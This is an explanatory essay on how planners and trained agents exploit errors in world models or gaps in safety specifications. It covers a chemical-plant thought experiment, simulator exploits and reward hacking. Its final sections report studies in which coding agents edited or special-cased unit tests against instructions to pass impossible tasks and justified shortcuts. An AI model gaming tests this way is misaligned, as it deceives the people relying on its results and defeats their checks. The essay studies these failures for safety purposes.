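# Exploiting world-model error versus exploiting gaps in the safety specification

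## Two ways a plan can pass a safety check and still do harm

Many automated systems choose what to do with a planner, which compares possible courses of action by their predicted results and picks one. Chess programs do this, and so does a robot controller that simulates a few hundred arm movements before it moves the arm. The predictions come from a world model, a description of what each action will lead to. Engineers can write that description by hand, as a set of physical equations, or train a neural network on recordings of past actions and their results.

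Where a bad plan could hurt someone, the planner also needs a limit on what it may choose. A safety specification is a rule, formal or learned, that sorts outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable. A safety check runs the plan through the world model and rejects it if the predicted probability of an unacceptable outcome is too high. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes giving AI systems mathematical guarantees of this form.

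A safety check is meant to prevent actual harm, meaning whatever the people responsible would judge harmful if they understood the outcome, whether or not the specification covers it. But the check only compares a prediction with a rule, so a harmful plan can pass in two ways. Either the prediction is wrong where the plan acts (a world-model error), or the prediction is right but the specification allows a harmful outcome (a specification gap). The two need largely different repairs. More weather data will improve a forecast of where a gas cloud drifts, but it won't add a missing gas to a list of forbidden ones. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two because a planner can fail even with accurate physical predictions if its costs and constraints leave out the hazard.

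A planner exploits an error or a gap when it chooses a plan because the flaw makes that plan look better than it is. This does not require intent, since a program that sorts plans by score and takes the top one can exploit a flaw without representing it. Training a policy, a rule for which action to take in each situation, can exploit flaws in the same way because training is also a search for whatever scores best.

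### A chemical plant with four plans

An imaginary chemical plant emits gas X, and a monitor at the fence measures how much escapes. The safety specification requires that the chance of a reading over 5 parts per million (ppm) stay below 1%. For simplicity, we assume that the monitor works perfectly and that somebody is harmed whenever the reading exceeds 5 ppm. The world model includes a wind model that predicts where the gas will go. Among the plans that pass the check, the planner picks the one worth most to the company.

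| Plan | Value | Predicted chance of breaking the rule | True chance of breaking the rule | True chance of harm | What is going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | The plant runs slowly; the model and the rule are both adequate |
| B | 100 | 0.2% | 30% | 30% | The wind model is wrong, and gas X drifts to the fence |
| C | 90 | 0% | 0% | 100% | The plant releases gas Y, which the rule does not cover and which makes neighbours ill |
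| D | 80 | 0% | 0% | 20% | The plant stores gas Y in a tank that cannot leak according to the model, but can in reality |

All four plans pass, and the planner picks plan B. Plan B is a clear case of world-model error, because the rule covers gas X and would have blocked the plan if the forecast had been accurate. Plan C is an equally clear case of a specification gap, because it would pass even if the model predicted the release of gas Y perfectly.

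Plan D is harder to classify. The model is wrong about the tank, but even if it had predicted the leak correctly, the plan would have passed the safety check, because the rule covers only gas X.

Leaving gas Y out of the rule is harmless at a plant that has no gas Y. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the available actions, so an incomplete specification is not necessarily unsafe. It becomes unsafe when the omission allows a harmful plan that the planner could find and carry out.

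### Why search finds the flawed plans

Such plans matter even though they are rare. Most ways of running the plant keep to ordinary conditions, where the wind model is good, and few involve gas Y. But the planner picks the plan it rates highest, not one at random, and a plan is more likely to be rated highest if some of its harm goes uncounted.

Suppose that one plan in 1,000 has a flaw that lets it pass the safety check and outscore every sound plan. A planner that compares 10 randomly drawn plans has about a 1% chance of encountering such a plan, and it will choose one if it does. If it compares 5,000 plans, the chance rises to 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, even though the world model and the safety rule are no worse. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives a related bound for systems that generate N candidate answers and keep one that a checker accepts. The success lost to wrong acceptances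 is at most N times the checker's average rate of accepting wrong answers, so the checker's mistakes matter little when N is small but can limit success when N is large.

The flaws can also be small. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is right on average. In its simplest illustration, reproduced in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error, and this rises to about 1.5 with ten options and about 3.2 with a thousand.

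An accurate value estimate even makes a plan less likely to be chosen. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) analyzes an auction with ten bidders for an item that is worth the same to all of them, where one bidder knows the true value and the other nine are guessing. The bidder who knows the value wins only when all nine others guess low, about once in 500 auctions. Likewise, a plan whose value the model estimates exactly will almost always lose to one of nine equally good plans whose values it gets wrong.

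A more accurate model helps, but accuracy is usually measured as an average, and a model with excellent average accuracy can still be wrong exactly where the optimiser ends up. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, construct a case with a single dial that runs from 0 to 1. The true benefit rises in a straight line until the dial is almost at 1, then falls to zero by the time it reaches 1. A straight line fits this nearly everywhere. If the drop takes up the last 1% of the range, the mean squared error is about 0.3% of the squared maximum benefit. The optimiser turns the dial to 1, where the model predicts 99.5% of the best achievable benefit and the true benefit is zero. More data of the same kind would not help, because the construction already assumes an infinite amount. A more realistic test in the paper simulated the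 placement of refugees in cities. No placement policy in the simulation could beat random assignment, but the standard evaluation method still reported employment gains of around 60%.

Learned world models behave the same way when a planner searches them hard enough. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested a planner that samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples again around those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. They executed its current plan after every round, which most benchmarks do not do. On a task of steering through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and then fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. The search had replaced working plans with failing ones that had a lower predicted cost. In seven of the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner tested,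 the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan from the same search had solved. In the other six, the figure was 8% or less.

*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of selection. The study used one fixed world model to rank plans for a simulated robot in a maze, then executed all the plans from identical starting states. For action sequences from the training recordings, predicted and actual results correlated at 0.41. For plans produced by a long search against the model, the correlation was −0.03, no better than chance. The average gap between the actual and the predicted error rose from 1.9 to 17.4. The two sets of plans differed only in their origin. Testing the model on recorded behaviour would have been badly misleading about its accuracy on the plans the planner was going to choose.

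Neither experiment had a safety rule, and the planners misjudged their distance to a goal. At the plant, the rule sets a limit on predicted risk, and the planner doesn't need to minimize that risk to meet it. Selection still favours plans that benefit from model error, but less directly. Plans with high output tend to send more gas towards the fence, so a sound check would reject many of them. The high-output plans that do pass will therefore include a disproportionate number whose risk the model underestimates.

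With a specification gap, the search favours the harmful plan because it is cheaper. Releasing gas Y costs less than treating it, and the rule doesn't penalise the damage, so plan C's value includes the saving but not the illness. *Goodhart's Curse*, by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes the general pattern: a system that optimises a stand-in for what people value will tend to find the places where the stand-in is higher than the real thing, and it will find more of them as it searches more options. This can happen without malice if the system has a very large number of options and prefers high scores.

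This argument is limited because, as the essay concedes, nobody has convincingly stated exactly when the curse applies. If a measured quantity and a valued one rise and fall together in a joint normal distribution, picking the highest measurement is still the best way to get a lot of what one values. The result will fall short of the measurement but still be very good. Selection guarantees overestimates, but whether an overestimated plan is also harmful depends on which plans lie at the extremes, and at the plant those are plans B, C and D.

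### Two replacement tests

When a plan passes the check but turns out to be harmful, two thought experiments help identify which failure was responsible. One replaces the world model with a perfectly accurate one, and the other replaces the safety specification with one that correctly defines harm.

The true-dynamics test replaces the world model's predictions with what would really happen and keeps the rule as written. The actual-harm test keeps the world model but replaces the rule with the judgement of the people responsible, so the check rejects any plan with a predicted chance of actual harm of 1% or more.

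| Plan | Original check | True-dynamics test | Actual-harm test | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (60) | passes, 0.1% | passes, 0.1% | passes, 0.1% | passes, 0.1% |
| B (100) | passes, 0.2% | fails, 30% | passes, 0.2% | fails, 30% |
| C (90) | passes, 0% | passes, 0% | fails, 100% | fails, 100% |
| D (80) | passes, 0% | passes, 0% | passes, 0% | fails, 20% |
| Planner's choice | B | C | B | A |

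The true-dynamics test catches plan B and the actual-harm test catches plan C, but plan D passes both. The true-dynamics test reveals the leak, but the safety rule does not prohibit leaking gas Y. The actual-harm test would count the leak as harm, but it still relies on the model, which predicts that the tank holds. Plan D is caught only when the true dynamics replace the model and actual harm replaces the rule. So even in this small example, "world-model error alone" and "specification gap alone" do not cover every harmful plan, and passing both tests does not show that a plan is safe.

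In the bottom row, a perfect world model moves the planner from plan B to plan C, which is worse for the neighbours, while a perfect standard of harm leaves it on plan B. Planning for the worst case over many world models has the same limit as the true-dynamics test, because it changes the predictions and not the rule. Fixing flaws one at a time does no better. If engineers fix the wind model and then extend the rule to cover gas Y, they rule out plans B and C, but the planner moves to plan D because nobody has checked the tank.

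Engineers already diagnose systems by replacing components. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) does this with a modular investment system, swapping in an ideal version of one component at a time and rerunning the whole system. Its rule for interpreting the results fits plan D well. A component was a bottleneck if replacing it recovers lost value, but recovering nothing doesn't rule the component out, because another component may be masking the repair, and some repairs work only together. So when a plan survives one of the tests, the component replaced in that test may still be at fault.

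By convention, Wang and colleagues assign each failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety goes wrong. Prediction comes before evaluation in their scheme, so plan D counts as a prediction failure. That label is defensible, but engineers who relied on it would fix the tank model and keep a rule that permits leaks of gas Y. Wang and colleagues use later stages to record how the first error spread. The gap in the plant's rule did not spread from the prediction error, because it existed before anyone modelled a tank. They also caution that a failure need not have one identifiable cause.

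Both tests also need something that the original check lacked. In practice, the true-dynamics test requires executing the plan or running it in a simulator accurate enough to stand in for reality. The actual-harm test requires people who understand the outcome and a world model that tracks gas Y, since nobody can judge a release that the predictions omit. Without an outside standard, a gap in a rule can't be detected. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured the effect of such a gap in a setting where the correct rules were fully known. Dropping one important rule from the checker changed 10.1% of all decisions, and an audit without the full rules could not have detected any difference.

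### An inequality for the chance of harm

A short piece of probability covers all four plans, including plan D. Let "specification violated" mean that the monitor reads over 5 ppm of gas X on a given run, and take every probability under the true dynamics, not the model's. Any harmful run either violates the specification or satisfies it, so

P(harm) = P(harm and specification violated) + P(harm and specification satisfied).

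Runs that are harmful and violate the specification are a subset of the runs that violate it. Dropping the word "harm" from the first term can therefore only make that term larger:

**P(harm) ≤ P(specification violated) + P(harm and specification satisfied).**

For plan B the right-hand side is 30% + 0%, for plan C it is 0% + 100%, and for plan D it is 0% + 20%. The bound is exact here because we assume that every reading over the limit does harm. A stricter rule than necessary would make the bound loose, because the first term would count a reading of 6 ppm even if it hurt nobody.

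The inequality holds for every plan because it assumes nothing about the planner, the model or the rule. However, its two terms do not correspond to the two kinds of flaw. Plan D's harm is counted entirely in the term for satisfied specifications, along with plan C's, even though plan D passed a check on actual harm only because of a world-model error.

A safety check gives only the model's estimate of the first term, which for plan B is 0.2% when the true value is 30%. To get from a passed check to a bound on harm, someone also has to show that the true chance of a violation is not much higher than the predicted one, and that harm without a violation is rare. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the other. For example, a perfect wind model would correct the estimate for plan B but make no difference to plan C.

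The safety bound in *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) does not cover the second part. The paper considers software agents whose memories may be out of date. The agent keeps a list of possible situations, or "worlds", and acts only if the action is safe in every world on the list. The bound on the chance of an unsafe action is α + β, where β is the chance that the true world was never proposed, and α limits the chance that a statistical filter removes the true world when it was proposed. Both terms concern whether the true world is on the list. A separate "safety map" defines what counts as safe in each world. The bound assumes this map is correct, and *SafeCommit* lists an incorrect map as a distinct cause of failure. If the plant used this method with a safety map that left out gas Y, plan C would be certified in every world on the list, however small α + β was.

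## Agents that exploit errors in a simulator

A simulator is a world model that an agent can act in. The agent picks an action, the simulator computes the result, and the agent picks again. It can practise this way millions of times without the expense or risk of injury of using the real system. But training favours whatever behaviour scores best, and where the simulator is wrong, that behaviour may work only in the simulator.

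### The VizDoom experiment

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives a standard example. It uses a level of VizDoom, a research version of the video game Doom, in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The level counts as solved when an agent averages more than 750 over 100 games.

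Ha and Schmidhuber built their simulator from recordings of 10,000 games played by an agent that acted at random, without using any of the game's code. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, called the latent state. A second network took the current latent state, the action and its own running memory of the game so far, and learned to predict the next latent state and whether the player would be dead. Feeding each prediction back in as the next starting point turned this second network into a playable game. The agent trained in this simulator used a single formula, with 1,088 adjustable weights, to map the latent state and the second network's memory to a move. An evolutionary search tried many settings of those weights in the simulated game and kept refining the ones with which the agent survived longest. Ha and Schmidhuber put the agent into the real game only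 after this training.

In the first attempts, the search found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. In some simulated games no fireball ever appeared, and when one began to form, the agent moved in a way that made it fade out, which is impossible in Doom itself. The second network was trained only on random play, and it reproduced even that roughly, since it could not keep track of how many monsters were in the room. Certain sequences of moves led to situations unlike its training data, where its predictions no longer resembled the game and the agent survived. The agent could also read the network's memory directly, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the internals of the game engine.

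The rule was sound because survival time is a sensible measure on this level, and using the same measure in the real game immediately exposed policies that exploited the simulator's errors. By the true-dynamics test, this is clearly a case of world-model error.

The remedy was to make the simulated game more random. The second network gives probabilities for several possible next states, and the simulator draws one. A setting called temperature controls the draw. Near zero, the simulator almost always picks the most likely state, and as the temperature rises, it picks unlikely ones more often. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent at each of five temperatures and then ran each agent in the real game 100 times.

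| Temperature | Average score in the simulated game | Average score in the real game | Simulated minus real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | +1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | +1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | +277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

For comparison, random play averages 210 in the real game, and the best score on the public leaderboard at the time was 820.

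The first row shows a large world-model error, but hardly an exploited one. At a temperature of 0.10 the monsters never fire, whatever the agent does. If a monster fires in 5% of frames, for example, a simulator that always takes the likeliest alternative will never let it fire. Every policy then gets a nearly perfect score, so the search has no basis for choosing between them, and the agent comes out about as good as random play. The scores at 0.50 are so similar that much the same was probably happening there.

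Randomness let the monsters fire again and made exploits harder to find. To put out a fireball, the agent has to control the network's internal numbers fairly precisely, and a random draw at every step disrupts that control. A policy that simply dodges can survive a bad draw, so it now scores higher than one that puts out fireballs.

The added randomness also made the simulated game less realistic. Fireballs swerved, and the player sometimes died for no visible reason. At a temperature of 1.30, the simulated game was so hard that the agent learned less, and its real score fell back to 753, though its results also varied much less from game to game. The simulated score didn't predict the real one. It was highest at 0.10, where the real score was lowest, so Ha and Schmidhuber had to test agents in the real game to find that 1.15 worked best.

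Extra randomness also does not make the model more accurate in situations that random play never reached. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting problem for self-driving cars. A planner that sticks to manoeuvres covered by its training data can rely on the model's predictions, but it will hardly drive better than the drivers in the data. Outside that range the predictions are unreliable, and the search favours manoeuvres that the model scores too highly. Some methods keep the planner near its data by penalising uncertainty. Qu and colleagues widen the data instead. Logs of competent driving contain few crashes, so they let half-trained driving agents make mistakes in a conventional driving simulator until the mistakes have consequences. An expert program then labels every moment with the action it would have taken.

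### Robots that practise in generated video

The two networks in the VizDoom simulator had about 6 million weights in total. By 2026, robotics researchers were using video generators with around 5 billion weights as simulators, and agents exploited errors in those too.

The policies take camera images and a written instruction as input and output arm movements. Engineers first train them to imitate human demonstrations, then try to improve them by trial and error. On a physical robot, this takes thousands of attempts that someone has to supervise and reset. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, first released in February 2026) moves the trial and error into a video model. The policy outputs a short run of movements, the video model generates the frames that should follow, and the policy uses those frames to choose its next movements. A small image classifier labels the task as successful or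 not from the generated frames. Training then shifts the policy towards the attempts that scored above their group's average.

A single imagined success can corrupt this process. Suppose eight attempts would all fail on a real robot, but in one of them the video shows the gripper closing on a banana that it would have missed. The usual formula subtracts the group's average reward, 1/8, from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, about 0.35. The false success gets a weight of +2.5 and each failure gets −0.35, so training pushes the policy strongly towards the movements that the video model gets wrong.

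Such errors also tend to become more common as training goes on. The video model builds on frames it generated itself, so a small early error grows over a long attempt. Meanwhile, the policy starts to make movements that were rare in the recordings the video model learned from.

Jiang and colleagues make three changes. They stabilize the video model by always giving it the first real frame of the attempt along with the latest frames it generated. They start some imagined attempts from recorded frames near the point where the policy usually fails, so the model has less to generate before that point. Partway through training, they also run the improved policy outside the video model, record 1,000 new attempts and retrain the video model on them. Ha and Schmidhuber proposed this kind of alternation between training and collecting new data in 2018, for tasks harder than their own.

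Most of the tests use LIBERO, a set of robot tasks in a conventional physics simulator, which stands in for the real world. With one demonstration per task, the policy succeeded in 40.5% of attempts before its imagined practice and 69.5% after it. This practice helped far more than ordinary trial and error in LIBERO, even though the video model had errors the policy could exploit. Trial and error reached only 44.6% with the same budget of 2,500 attempts and no video model.

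The learning curves show the exploitation more directly. Before the retraining, the success rate inside the video model could keep climbing while the success rate in LIBERO lagged behind. Afterwards the two moved closer together. However, LIBERO replaces both the video model and the image classifier that judged success, so the gap has two possible causes. The video may have shown successful grasps that would have slipped, which is a world-model error, or the classifier may have accepted frames that showed a failure, which is a specification gap. The curves are not enough to determine which happened, and the retraining on new attempts was meant to correct the world-model error.

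In *HaWMPO* (September 2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues leave the video model unchanged and add a second network that grades its output. This network takes eight generated frames and the movements that were supposed to produce them, and gives a score H between 0 (faithful) and 1 (badly wrong). They trained it by comparing generated frames with real footage for depth, motion, visual content and image quality. During policy training, the reward R for each run of movements is multiplied by (1 − αH), where α sets how much a high H lowers the reward.

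The grader seems to work. On 50 short clips that people had labelled, it gave a clip with errors a worse grade than a faithful one about 94% of the time. Image quality was not a sign of accuracy, and grading by it alone got this right only 31% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

Discounting a success affects the policy only if the group also contains a success with a better grade. The formula compares each reward with the rest of its group, so shrinking the reward for a group's only success also shrinks the average and the spread, and the weight stays at +2.5. In a group of eight with two successes, one at H = 0.1 and one at H = 0.8, the weights are +1.9 and +1.3 when α is 0.3, so the policy still moves a good way towards the doubtful success at H = 0.8. When α is 1, the weights are +2.4 and +0.2.

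This may partly explain why the results are uneven. After 200 training steps with α at 0.3, the grader raised success from 69.2% to 77.2% on LIBERO's Spatial tasks and from 49.6% to 52.2% on its Object tasks, but lowered it from 64.0% to 61.6% on its Goal tasks. Raising α to 1 brought the Goal tasks to 66.2%. As with the temperature in VizDoom, finding the right α requires scores measured outside the learned simulator.

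The table below lists the comparisons that come closest to showing each remedy's effect. WMPO, an earlier method, trains policies in a different video model and lacks these safeguards.

| Test | Before imagined practice | Imagined practice without the remedy | Imagined practice with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, LIBERO, two groups of tasks | 50.0% | 77.5% without retraining the model; 79.7% without the late starts | 82.5% |
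| Chen and colleagues, LIBERO, three groups of tasks | 48.7% | 60.9% | 63.7% |
| Jiang and colleagues, Franka arm, three tasks | 51.1% | 64.5% (WMPO) | 80.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues, Piper arm, three tasks | 15.5% | 18.9% (WMPO) | 28.9% |
| Chen and colleagues, G1 robot, two tasks | 67.5% | 72.5% (WoVR) | 80.0% |

In LIBERO, where the researchers could switch off one remedy at a time, each adds about three to five percentage points on average. Most of the improvement comes simply from practising in the video model. The fair baseline for the retraining is the 77.5% version, which used the same number of recorded attempts, all from the original policy. The differences on physical robots are larger but are weaker evidence for the remedies. WMPO and WoVR differ in their video models as well as their safeguards, so the 15-point gap between them on the Franka arm can't all be attributed to the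 safeguards. On the G1 robot, Chen and colleagues made 20 attempts per task with each method, so 72.5% and 80.0% are 29 and 32 successes out of 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an October follow-up, addresses longer tasks. It divides each task into stages and starts each imagined attempt from recorded frames at the beginning of a stage, so the video model's errors in one stage can't carry over into the next. When a physical robot packed a phone in four stages, the success rate rose from 30% with the imitation-trained policy to 75%. The average gain across six physical tasks was 16.7 points. Starting attempts at later stages also gives the policy more practice on them, which probably explains some of the improvement independently of model error.

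Zhou and colleagues also had trouble with randomness in the robot's movements. Trial and error needs some, but when it was jerky, the video model's predictions got worse. They replaced it with one random push that applies to a whole run of movements. Noise in the agent's actions takes the simulator further from its training data, whereas the noise that helped in VizDoom was in the simulator's predictions and made the 2018 exploits harder to carry out.

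### Evolved creatures and the braking program

Handwritten simulators have the same weakness. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who evolve programs, robots and virtual creatures. These researchers generate many variants, score each with a formula called a fitness function, breed from the highest scorers and repeat. Most of the simulators in these stories are ordinary physics code with no neural network, and evolution still produced variants that exploited their bugs.

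In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for landing aircraft on a carrier. The plane hooks onto a cable, and the software controls the braking pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good program stops the plane quickly without putting too much force on it. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect programs turned up almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. The simulator could store a force only up to a certain size, and larger forces rolled over to zero. It therefore recorded no force for programs that braked with enormous force, and so no stress on the plane, the hook, the cable or the pilot. This error was worse than the one in the chemical plant's wind model, which understated the risk of one plan, because Feldt's simulator ranked some of the most violent landings possible as the best.

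Several of the virtual creatures evolved to exploit flaws in the simulated physics. The computer artist and researcher Karl Sims evolved swimmers in a simulator that calculated motion in discrete steps, and fast movements accumulated errors that gave the swimmers free energy. They evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which sent them speeding through the water. Creatures that Sims bred for jumping knocked two corners of their bodies together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that used coarser time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. Their undersides sank into the floor between steps, and the force that corrected this made them vibrate across the ground.

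Fixing the bug sometimes solved the problem. Sims's creatures went on to evolve many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. Fixing the error didn't work for William Punch, who was working with a group of physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The first result put all the atoms on the same point. The physicists changed their energy model to rule this out, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

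### What the simulator is for

People who collect these cases have found them hard to sort, even though a simulator bug is by definition something the simulator gets wrong and so seems to count as world-model error. Lehman and colleagues separate misspecified fitness functions from bugs that evolution uncovered, and they put the carbon atoms case in the first group even though the fault lay in the physicists' energy model. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel with 26 newer stories, draws a similar line between agents that game the objective and agents that exploit the environment, and it puts the VizDoom case in the second group.

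Two of their other cases are harder to classify. In a hide-and-seek experiment with an endless playing field, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The designers added both boundary walls and a penalty for leaving the area, and Dharna and colleagues concede that the case could belong to either group. In a set of StarCraft II battles, agents meant to learn to command troops ran outside the zone in which they had control. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought competently on their behalf. The designers changed the boundary so that this no longer happened. Dharna and colleagues write that the case would count as reward hacking if the designers had penalised the handover instead.

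Classifying an exploit by its repair doesn't help engineers choose the repair, because they get the label only after choosing. The designers' choice of repair also did not change what the StarCraft agents had done. The simulator's purpose is a better basis for classification, because engineers know it before anything goes wrong.

A simulator can have a world-model error only if it is meant to predict something outside itself. Feldt's simulator was meant to predict what would happen to real planes on a real ship, so it was a world-model error when it reported zero force for a landing that would tear a plane apart. In the video game NERO, players train squads of robots that evolve during play. Lehman and colleagues report that the robots evolved a wiggle that took them straight up vertical walls, thanks to a little-known bug in the game engine. The engine was not meant to predict anything outside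 the game, and the robots really did climb the walls in the only world they would ever be in, so the true-dynamics test would have changed nothing. The failure was a specification gap, because the rule rewarded getting to the other side of the wall without requiring the robots to walk around it. The gap was harmless, unless the game's designers count a spoiled game as harm.

If someone uses the same engine, with the same bug, to plan routes for a physical warehouse robot, the search finds the same wiggle and the robot drives into a wall. The bug is now a world-model error, even though the code has not changed.

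By the same reasoning, the carbon case belongs with Feldt's planes, because the physicists wanted a structure that real carbon could form and their energy model was wrong about real carbon. The reasoning also applies to an evolutionary algorithm that played the Atari game Q\*bert. It found a sequence of moves after which the platforms blink and the game awards a huge number of points, raising the record from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The points were valid under the game's code. If the researchers wanted skilled play, the score was a flawed specification, and if they only wanted points, nothing went wrong.

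An exploit of the environment does not need a simulator. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell evolved physical circuits to generate a steady oscillating signal. One high-scoring circuit was actually a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers and amplified them. Because the score was based on only two milliseconds of output at a time, the amplified signal seemed steady enough. Dharna and colleagues group this with VizDoom, since both exploit something in the surroundings. But the circuit ran in the real world from the start, so no prediction could have been wrong, and the only flaw was in the score.

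NERO's developers wrongly assumed that walls stop robots, which explains how the gap in their rule arose. But the search never used that assumption. Everything it relied on to rank behaviours was true of the game, so a more accurate world model would not have helped.

The simulator's purpose also affects which repairs are possible. NERO's developers could fix the flaw in the engine because they controlled the engine and the robots existed only within it. Feldt could correct the force calculation, but that would only make the simulator a more accurate description of aircraft carrier landings, so it would still have to be checked against real ones.

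LIBERO can serve either as the reality that a model is judged against or as the model itself. In the experiments with WoVR and HaWMPO, it serves as the reality, and the video model is judged against it. Suppose a policy exploited a fault in LIBERO's contact physics to pick up objects that no gripper could hold. The policy would pass the true-dynamics test, because in those experiments the test consists of running the policy in LIBERO. In the benchmark results, this would be a specification gap, because the policy would succeed by the benchmark's rules in a way that nobody wanted. If an engineer then installed the same policy on a physical arm, the fault would become a world-model error, and the arm would drop the objects.

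## Agents that predict correctly and satisfy a flawed rule

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, by trial and error in the game itself. Most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress. OpenAI used the points as the reward, assuming that a high-scoring agent would also finish the race.

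OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored 20% higher on average than human players. This became a standard example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated reward while doing badly on what the designers wanted the reward to measure.

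A planner with a perfect world model, able to predict every fire, collision and point, would still choose the lagoon, because completing the course in the normal way can't earn as many points. According to Google DeepMind (2020), the reward for targets changed the optimal policy, which is the policy that earns the most reward. The case therefore passes the true-dynamics test, like plan C at the chemical plant. Better prediction could even make the outcome worse, since an agent too weak to discover the lagoon might have finished the race.

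Fixing the flaw requires changing the reward. Google DeepMind notes that extra rewards can alter the optimal policy unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, this means giving each position a number, such as the distance covered along the course, and setting the extra reward to the change in that number. A boat that circles then loses on one half of the lap what it gains on the other, so a full lap adds no reward, whereas the CoastRunners targets reward the boat again on every lap.

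### Coding agents that pass the tests

Language-model agents that write software face a similar kind of reward. An agent reads a task, writes and runs code, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Unit tests then grade the work by running the code on particular inputs and comparing the outputs with expected answers. An agent can pass the tests without doing the task, but how often this happens is hard to measure because a cheat and an honest solution get the same grade.

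*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. The tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming puzzles, and SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in large open-source projects. A language model altered the tests to contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, it changed a single expected answer, for example requiring a function to return 3 when the correct result was 2. In the "conflicting" version, it kept the correct test and added another that required a different answer to the same question.

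For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran the altered tests on the known correct fix and the unrepaired code, and threw out any task where either passed. The final set had 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks, each in both versions. The researchers told the agent to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. The agent could open and edit the test files, and it had up to ten submissions, with feedback after each failure. An agent that followed the instructions would score 0%.

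GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting version, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Cheating was much rarer on the short puzzles, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off versions. On SWE-bench, the agents cheated more on tasks that were easy in their original form, so the difficulty of the honest work does not explain the cheating.

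Tests that accept such code have a specification gap, but the written instructions do not, since they forbid exactly what the agents did. The effect of the instructions varied widely. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt only told them to implement the task and not to modify the tests. The strict wording reduced this to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the strict wording only lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. Giving the agent a phrase to submit to request human intervention worked better, cutting the rate to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3, though it helped much less with Opus 4.1.

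### Evidence that the agent foresaw the result

A high score alone does not show foresight. The evolved creatures that exploited physics bugs had none, and an agent with ten submissions could also find a cheat by trial and error. The code an agent writes is better evidence of foresight. In one conflicting task, the tests required the same value to equal two different words. GPT-5 wrote a new type of value that counts as equal to any word, and added a comment that this was "to satisfy tests expecting flexible equality". In another, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code that recognised the inputs of one particular test, counted the calls and returned a different answer on the second call.

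An agent presumably had to work out what the tests would do to write such code, and its prediction was correct, because the tests passed. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the cheating rate fell to nearly zero, as one would expect if the cheats relied on knowing what the tests contained. Hiding the tests also reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agents solved.

The agents' written reasoning is also evidence. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. In 72% of the reward-hacking episodes, the model gave an explicit rationale for the shortcut, often presenting it as a legitimate way to solve the problem. An agent that explains a shortcut before taking it has foreseen at least part of the result.

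An agent that correctly predicts how to satisfy a flawed rule may still be wrong about what the user wants. Zhong and colleagues describe a task to stop a piece of software from using two outdated setting names. Claude Opus 4.1 made the code give priority to an outdated name, as the altered test required, and justified this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task. If it misunderstood, only its prediction of the user's wishes would need correcting, because it predicted the test correctly.

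### How much current models differ

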